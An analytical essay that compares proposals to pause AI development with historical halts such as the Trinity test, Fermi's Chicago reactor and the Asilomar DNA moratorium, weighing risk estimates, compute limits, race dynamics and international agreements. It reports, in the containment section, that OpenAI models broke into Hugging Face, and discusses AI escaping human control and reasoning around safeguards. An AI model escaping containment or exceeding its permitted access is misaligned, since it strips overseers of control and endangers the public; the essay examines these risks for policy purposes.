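Amodei and Lifland disagree about how long it will take to make AI safe. Earlier halts can't settle that, but they can show what a halt needs in order to work. People arguing about AI mostly cite the Trinity test and the Asilomar meeting, and they often get the history wrong.

### Trinity as a warning and as a model

Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, signed the July 2026 statement on pacing AI development. In a comment in *Pacing the Frontier*, Zhao wrote that the makers of the atomic bomb feared it could set fire to all the oxygen in the air but tested it anyway. Zhao feared that competition with China would push AI developers into similar gambles.

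The physicists had worried about nitrogen, not oxygen. By July 1945 those closest to the problem had calculated that nitrogen would not burn, so they did not go ahead believing that it might. One reply to Zhao overcorrected by putting the probability of ignition at zero. LA-602 still called for further work a year after the test, and nobody measured the key reaction until the 1950s.

An earlier episode in the same project is a better example for Zhao's argument. In 1942 Enrico Fermi built the first nuclear reactor under the stands of a football field at the University of Chicago. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* recounts that Arthur Compton approved it knowing that a runaway reaction in the city would be a disaster. Compton chose not to tell the university's president, a lawyer, and later explained that the president could only have said no.

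Compton described his attitude to igniting the atmosphere very differently. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, quotes his recollection that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Within the same year, he seems to have accepted the risk of a local disaster to work faster but refused to risk a global one.

The physicist Max Tegmark tells the Trinity story as an example of prudence. With three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he wrote *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which studies how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. They define the "Compton constant" as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control, and want developers to calculate it. According to *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, Tegmark calculated a 90 per cent probability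 that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

Tegmark and the students themselves call the Compton story "apocryphal". Kent thinks Compton probably did tell Pearl Buck about a limit of three in a million, since he never corrected the article, but cannot see how any meaningful calculation could have produced that figure. The physicists compared energy lost with energy gained, using assumptions meant to exaggerate the danger. The Compton constant would instead be a best estimate from a model of supervision. Tegmark and the students admit that their test settings are simplified.

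An estimated risk as high as 90 per cent doesn't have to be accurate to matter, though. If there is an even chance that the model behind it is worthless, and the true risk in that case is only 1 per cent, the total risk is still more than 45 per cent. An error in physicists' tiny risk estimates for colliders could mean that the true danger is a thousand times larger. An error in the AI estimate would probably mean that the danger is smaller, but still too large to ignore.

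Developers would also run this risk each time they relied on weaker systems to supervise a stronger one. The paper therefore proposes measuring a "control half-life", the time until the chance that they are still in control falls to one half. If each new generation carried a 10 per cent risk of losing control, that chance would drop below half at the seventh generation.

### Asilomar on both sides

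Asilomar appeals both to people who want to pause AI development and to those who want it to continue under rules. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, held an AI conference there in 2017, and its 2023 letter asking for a pause quoted the principles agreed at that meeting. Those who prefer rules to a pause can point out that the biologists' 1975 meeting ended a halt and let most of the work resume.

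The biologists' halt was much narrower than the one the letter asked for. They put off two types of experiment for seven months, while the letter asked every laboratory to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4.

The case for regulated progress also omits that biologists resumed because they had agreed on how to contain each kind of experiment, and that they still ruled some out altogether. An AI developer who cites Asilomar as a reason to continue should therefore be able to say how the work will be contained and what remains forbidden.

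### Is there a theory that gives an upper limit?

In 1946, physicists could put an upper limit on the energy a burning region of air would gain, because they understood the forces between nuclei. Nobody has an equivalent theory for AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) states that nobody can be sure why an AI made a particular choice, or predict how it will behave in circumstances unlike its training.

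People therefore rely on judgement. Scher and colleagues report that Yoshua Bengio has put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent and Dario Amodei at 10 to 25 per cent. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. These figures show that many informed people are worried about the risk, but unlike LA-602, they do not set an upper limit on it.

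LA-602's argument from size is the most promising one to apply to AI. Trinity was far too small to heat enough air, however the nitrogen reaction behaved. A developer might similarly argue that a system trained with little computing power is too limited to be dangerous, even if nobody understands how it works.

This argument holds only for a while, because the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance falls over time, while the energy needed to heat a sphere of air is the same as it was in 1946. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic wrote in a personal capacity, cites an estimate that the computing power needed halves about every eight months. At that rate, a system that is safely out of reach today would need only an eighth as much computing power in two years.

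Even when the theory is good, it matters who checks the calculations. Ord is not convinced that the physicists managed the risk of ignition well. Secrecy kept outsiders from reviewing their calculations, so the work received less scrutiny than an ordinary academic paper, and the physicists wanted their country to have the bomb. Ord thinks they should have been less than 1 per cent likely to make a major error. Yet they made one in a similar calculation for Castle Bravo, when they had had more time and knew more.

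AI companies also keep their methods secret and benefit when the risk is judged to be low. This part of the precedent applies to them even if no one finds a theory of AI risk.

Biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 partly because they had no theory to predict the risks, so the lack of such a theory for AI is not an argument against stopping. Before the Trinity test, physicists calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. AI developers cannot do a similar calculation for a potentially dangerous system because they have no theory to base it on.

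### Can anyone measure how close danger is?

A nuclear engineer knows that danger begins when k-effective reaches 1, whatever the shape of the tank. AI developers have many tests of what their systems can do, but no agreed score at which a system would escape control. Physicists could locate their threshold by deliberately crossing it from a control room a quarter of a mile away, but AI developers have no safe way to do the same.

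The best substitute so far is the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². They admit that nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system.

Their limit still has some basis. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as they would allow, and people have lived with models of that size without a catastrophe. A limit below that size therefore leaves some margin, even if nobody knows where the danger starts. But better algorithms will use up that margin, because each year the same computation produces a more capable model.

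In her comment in *Pacing the Frontier*, Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research at Meta, objects to "arbitrary thresholds" that miss the real risk and hold back innovation. Some people in the nuclear industry also called their industry's safety margin arbitrary. Regulators could defend it because they knew roughly how large past errors in the data and computer codes had been. AI developers have only a short record of errors, all from systems weaker than the ones they plan to build.

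A limit on computation can also mislead, because it applies equally to systems that may pose different risks. Carlsmith warns against thinking of AI as moving along one line from weak to dangerous. A narrow system that does one job extremely well may be harmless, while a more general system that can pursue its own plans may not be.

### Would containment hold?

Containment allowed biologists to resume work in 1975 without knowing how dangerous it was. It helped that bacteria do not look for weaknesses in a laboratory, but AI systems can look for weaknesses in their containment, as OpenAI models showed when they broke into Hugging Face.

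People who think AI can be contained can reasonably point out that models run on chips that people can guard, disconnect or switch off. OpenAI has already barred internet access while it trains frontier models. The escapes so far did limited damage, and developers learned from them where their safeguards had failed, much as nuclear laboratories learned from accidents small enough to survive.

But AI developers lose more by isolating their work than biologists did. A biologist could learn a great deal from bacteria that never left a sealed cabinet. Companies sell AI systems to write software, search the web and deal with customers, so a fully isolated system would be worth much less to them. Isolation can also fail through theft, because a trained model is a set of numbers that a thief can copy.

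Lessons from one system's escape may not apply to the next system, either. Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on AI safety at Google, writes in *Pacing the Frontier* that developers can test whether an AI behaves well, but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters".

Mirror bacteria are a closer comparison to advanced AI than recombinant *E. coli*. The biologists who warned about mirror bacteria feared that they might evolve around any safeguards, or that somebody might build a version without safeguards. AI systems may be able to reason their way around safeguards without evolving, and somebody might also build one that has none.

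### How many people must agree, and what do rivals gain?

The 1974 moratorium held in a small field that depended largely on one source of money, and anyone who broke it would have gained a few months at most. AI development involves rich companies in at least two rival countries. Ord describes an attempt at secrecy before the war that had more in common with AI development.

In March 1939 Leo Szilard, Edward Teller and Fermi met in New York to decide whether to publish evidence that uranium might sustain a chain reaction. Fermi wanted to publish but accepted the majority's decision not to. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, in March and April. On 29 April the German government held a secret meeting on fission and then started a project.

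Withholding results sometimes worked. Fermi agreed to hold back his measurements of graphite, which probably left the Germans dependent on heavy water, a rarer material whose supply the Allies could sabotage. In 1940 Szilard persuaded another physicist, Louis Turner, to delay a paper on how to make what was later called plutonium. Both times, the few people who had the key result were willing to listen to Szilard. Secrecy failed when a single team in Paris refused to.

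Whether rivals will stop also depends on what they would gain by carrying on. People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith argues that it may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side does best to cooperate as long as the other does too. He illustrates this with made-up odds for a race to build superintelligence:

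| What happens | Chance of extinction | Who shapes the world if people survive |
|---|---|---|
| You build it first | 50% | You |
| Your rival builds it first | 60% | Your rival |
| Neither of you rushes | 10% | Something in between |

If your rival is rushing, you do better to rush too, because winning lowers the chance of extinction and gives you the world you prefer. But if your rival holds back, rushing raises the chance of extinction from 10 to 50 per cent.

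A little arithmetic shows how strong the reason to hold back is. Count extinction as 0, a world shaped by you as 1, and a world shaped by your rival as v, with the shared outcome halfway between the last two. If your rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5, while holding back is worth

0.9 × (1 + v) / 2.

Holding back is better if v is above about 0.11. On these odds, racing against a rival who has stopped makes sense only if you think living in the rival's world would be barely better than extinction.

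This works only if both sides believe odds like these. As Carlsmith points out, a government that thinks the danger is imaginary will race regardless. An agreement depends partly on persuading people that the risk is real. The biologists of 1974 had largely persuaded one another of the risk before they asked anyone to stop.

Mistakes about rivals also matter. Many scientists joined the bomb project because they feared a German bomb, but Germany had given its own programme low priority by 1942. Einstein later said he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail. In 1943, fear that Germany might poison food with radioactive material led American scientists to start theoretical work on the same kind of weapon. But better information might also have sped up the race. Ord thinks that if the Germans had known how far the Americans had got in 1942, they would probably have expanded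 their own project.

The American lead in AI seems to be short. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, and concludes that a country gains little by dropping safety rules to move faster. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Such a short lead is a poor reason to race, but it also limits how long one country could pause alone before others caught up.

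### Would anyone recognise the dangerous step?

The bomb designers knew exactly when they would first set off a nuclear explosion, and biologists would know if somebody made a mirror ribosome. The nearest equivalent in AI to such a recognizable step is the start of a large training run, which needs thousands of expensive chips and a lot of electricity. Anthropic chose that step as the place to stop when it put off pretraining its next model.

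Many AI researchers worry most about research passing from people to machines, a change that has no such starting point. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, writes in *Pacing the Frontier* that the company's models do more of the work every month, including designing experiments and analysing the results. Alex Cloud, a colleague, was still writing code by hand a year earlier but now gives Claude general instructions and lets it run the experiments. The change could happen in this way without anyone being able to name the month in which they should have stopped.

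Even without a sharp threshold, governments could choose a stopping point, such as the first time AI systems design and train a successor without human help. People could recognise that event, but it might come when the danger is already close. The mirror ribosome appeals to biologists as a stopping point because it is still far from a living organism. Nobody has found a step in automated research that is both as easy to recognise and as far from the danger.

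### Why set the trigger early?

An if-then commitment covers only hazards that somebody has named. As systems become more capable than the people who check them, they may fail in ways that nobody has named. A rule triggered only by named warning signs would then protect people least from the most powerful systems.

If that is right, developers should stop earlier, while people can still describe what they fear and tell whether it has happened. Nuclear engineers reason similarly when they leave a larger margin for materials that their experiments did not cover, because they are further from anything they have checked, even though they do not know what mistake they might be making.

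Setting up a halt also takes time. Song writes that a way of pacing AI "cannot be safely invented in the middle of a crisis". The US government finished its 2026 policy on pathogen research almost eleven months late, and that policy covered a much smaller field.

The least certain step in the argument is that hazards will become harder to specify. Better methods of examining a model's inner workings might make later systems easier to check than present ones, and AI might help find dangers that people had missed. But a developer who waits for such methods needs to have them before systems become dangerous.

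Both sides in a dispute over risk may think they are being cautious. When Szilard and Fermi argued about secrecy, Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Ord saw the same confusion in discussions of AI safety, where developers thought it cautious to assume that progress would not be faster than expected, and safety specialists thought it cautious to assume that it would.

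When a mistake cannot be undone, Szilard's meaning is the more useful one. Confident dismissals by experts are also weak evidence. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading atomic physicist of the time, called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine", and within days Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

### What early stopping would cost

Early triggers will sometimes stop work that would have done no harm. The recombinant DNA rules did this because the weakened laboratory bacteria were far safer than the scientists who wrote them feared. The rules delayed some experiments by a couple of years but did not prevent a large industry from developing. The losses from a long halt to AI would be much greater, so its supporters need a better argument than the fact that biology recovered from its delay.

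Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that counts only the interests of people alive now. If safe superintelligence would greatly lengthen human life, then in each year of delay some people will die who might have lived to benefit. Delay is therefore worthwhile only while it reduces the risk from AI faster than people die of other causes. Bostrom concludes that a delay of a few years at most is usually justified, even if the initial risk is as high as 99 per cent, because the case for waiting depends on how quickly the risk falls.

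Carlsmith thinks that future generations should count too, which allows a longer delay. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent, and he puts the yearly chance of a civilisation-ending disaster from other causes at about 0.1 per cent. On those figures, another year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He expects that safety research could easily produce that reduction each year for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

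This suggests restarting work when another year of waiting would no longer reduce the risk by that much. That condition is more reasonable than waiting for proof that AI is safe, which might never come. But it depends on knowing how fast the risk is falling, and nobody can measure the risk at all.

An early limit may also be set in the wrong place. A limit on computation could block a harmless model and miss a dangerous one that uses better algorithms. The biologists of 1974 had a similar problem with experiments on animal DNA, and left these to individual judgement because the fears about them were vague. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues has an essential provision that lets members change its thresholds. The first recombinant DNA guidelines had no such provision and soon fell behind the science.

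Perhaps the most serious objection is that careful developers would stop and careless ones would not. Carlsmith works out how long a lead would last if the leaders paused while everyone else kept improving their algorithms at the recent rate. A developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress would probably slow with fewer people working on it, although AI systems that do research could speed it up again.

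Ordinary regulation could deal with much of this within one country. Carlsmith suggests requiring a neutral body's approval for each dangerous step, much as regulators certify aircraft without building them. That would stop a reckless company from gaining an advantage over its domestic rivals, but it would not bind companies abroad.

### Proposals for an international halt

Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that the United States and China halt advanced AI development together and bring in other countries, using sanctions if necessary. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Governments would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer. People could keep using existing AI systems. The halt would last until researchers knew how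 to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

They concede that the United States would lose its lead, that everyone would give up some benefits of AI, and that inspections could expose secrets or give authoritarian governments new opportunities. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction far beyond what regulators tolerate elsewhere. They also say that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

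Chips are easier to police than algorithms. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could control computing power well enough to hold back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years. But governments would need frightening surveillance powers to be sure that nobody was secretly improving algorithms. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years, violating a treaty that had no effective means of inspection.

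Carlsmith worries most that an enforced halt would concentrate power, especially if one country or joint project ended up controlling the most advanced AI. The biology cases offer little guidance on this risk. The National Institutes of Health could decide who worked with recombinant DNA, but nobody thought this would let it dominate other countries.

Ending such a halt safely might be harder than starting it. Before an international body approved a new system, its inspectors would need to examine the developer's methods, and some of them might leak what they learned to a rival government. If the body could not inspect methods securely, the halt would have no workable condition for resuming development, and countries might leave when they lost patience.

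Secrecy may protect less than governments think. During the war, Niels Bohr proposed bringing the Soviet Union into the bomb project as a partner to avoid an arms race. Winston Churchill blocked the idea, but Soviet spies already had many of the secrets he wanted to protect. If AI companies cannot keep their methods from rival governments either, sharing some of those methods with inspectors would give away less than it seems.

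Attempts to control nuclear weapons suggest that success also depends on rivals having comparable power and a shared interest in limits. Hatz describes the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled nuclear materials and all dangerous nuclear work. One study in Hatz's review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading.

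Scher and colleagues avoid part of that problem by making China and the United States the first members of the council that would govern their agreement. Other countries might still see it as a way for two powers to keep control of AI, a complaint many have made about nuclear weapons. The agreement would also require both governments to fear AI more than they fear each other.

### What can a handful of cases prove?

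Halts become famous because they are unusual, so a collection of them makes restraint look more common and more dramatic than it is. Such a collection leaves out the many times when researchers had doubts and carried on. Most people remember Fermi's reactor as a triumph, though it was a dangerous experiment and nobody told the head of the university about it.

The record also omits quiet decisions to give up a technology, which biases it in the other direction. In *Paths Untaken*, Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argues that technologies nobody built are hard to study, so historians probably underestimate how often people held back, or mistake their reasons. The German bomb project shows how easily the reasons can be mistaken, because Albert Speer's story about Hitler's fear of setting the planet on fire is much more memorable than a shortage of resources. Maas concludes that people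 should be slightly more optimistic about restraint, but not that it would be easy or wise for AI.

Disasters that never came are also hard to learn from. If people feared something that would have killed everyone, the historical record could only contain a false alarm, because otherwise nobody would be left to write it. We can learn more from smaller dangers, but there are few cases. Even eight unrelated episodes without a disaster would be consistent with a chance of disaster as high as 31 per cent in each.

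Ord warns against relying too heavily on the history of the atomic bomb alone, calling it an account of "another traveller's journey in a nearby land". That history does offer more than one comparison, since all five major powers in the war tried to build a bomb and their projects went differently. Ord also suggests studying other urgent projects, including radar, the space race and the sequencing of the human genome. Each of these reached its goal, so studying them would teach us a lot about how teams race but little about how they stop.

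Hatz argues that precedents are useful even when they differ greatly from AI. They help people think about rivalry, avoid policies that have failed, and take bold proposals more seriously, and none of these uses requires a representative sample.

A single case can also disprove a sweeping claim. The 1974 moratorium shows that scientists will sometimes stop promising work voluntarily, and Castle Bravo shows that experts with a sound theory can still overlook an important reaction. Neither case shows how often this happens. Anyone who quotes odds that an AI halt will succeed, based on half a dozen earlier halts, is expressing an opinion as a number of successes in a number of trials, a practice Frank Knight described in 1921.
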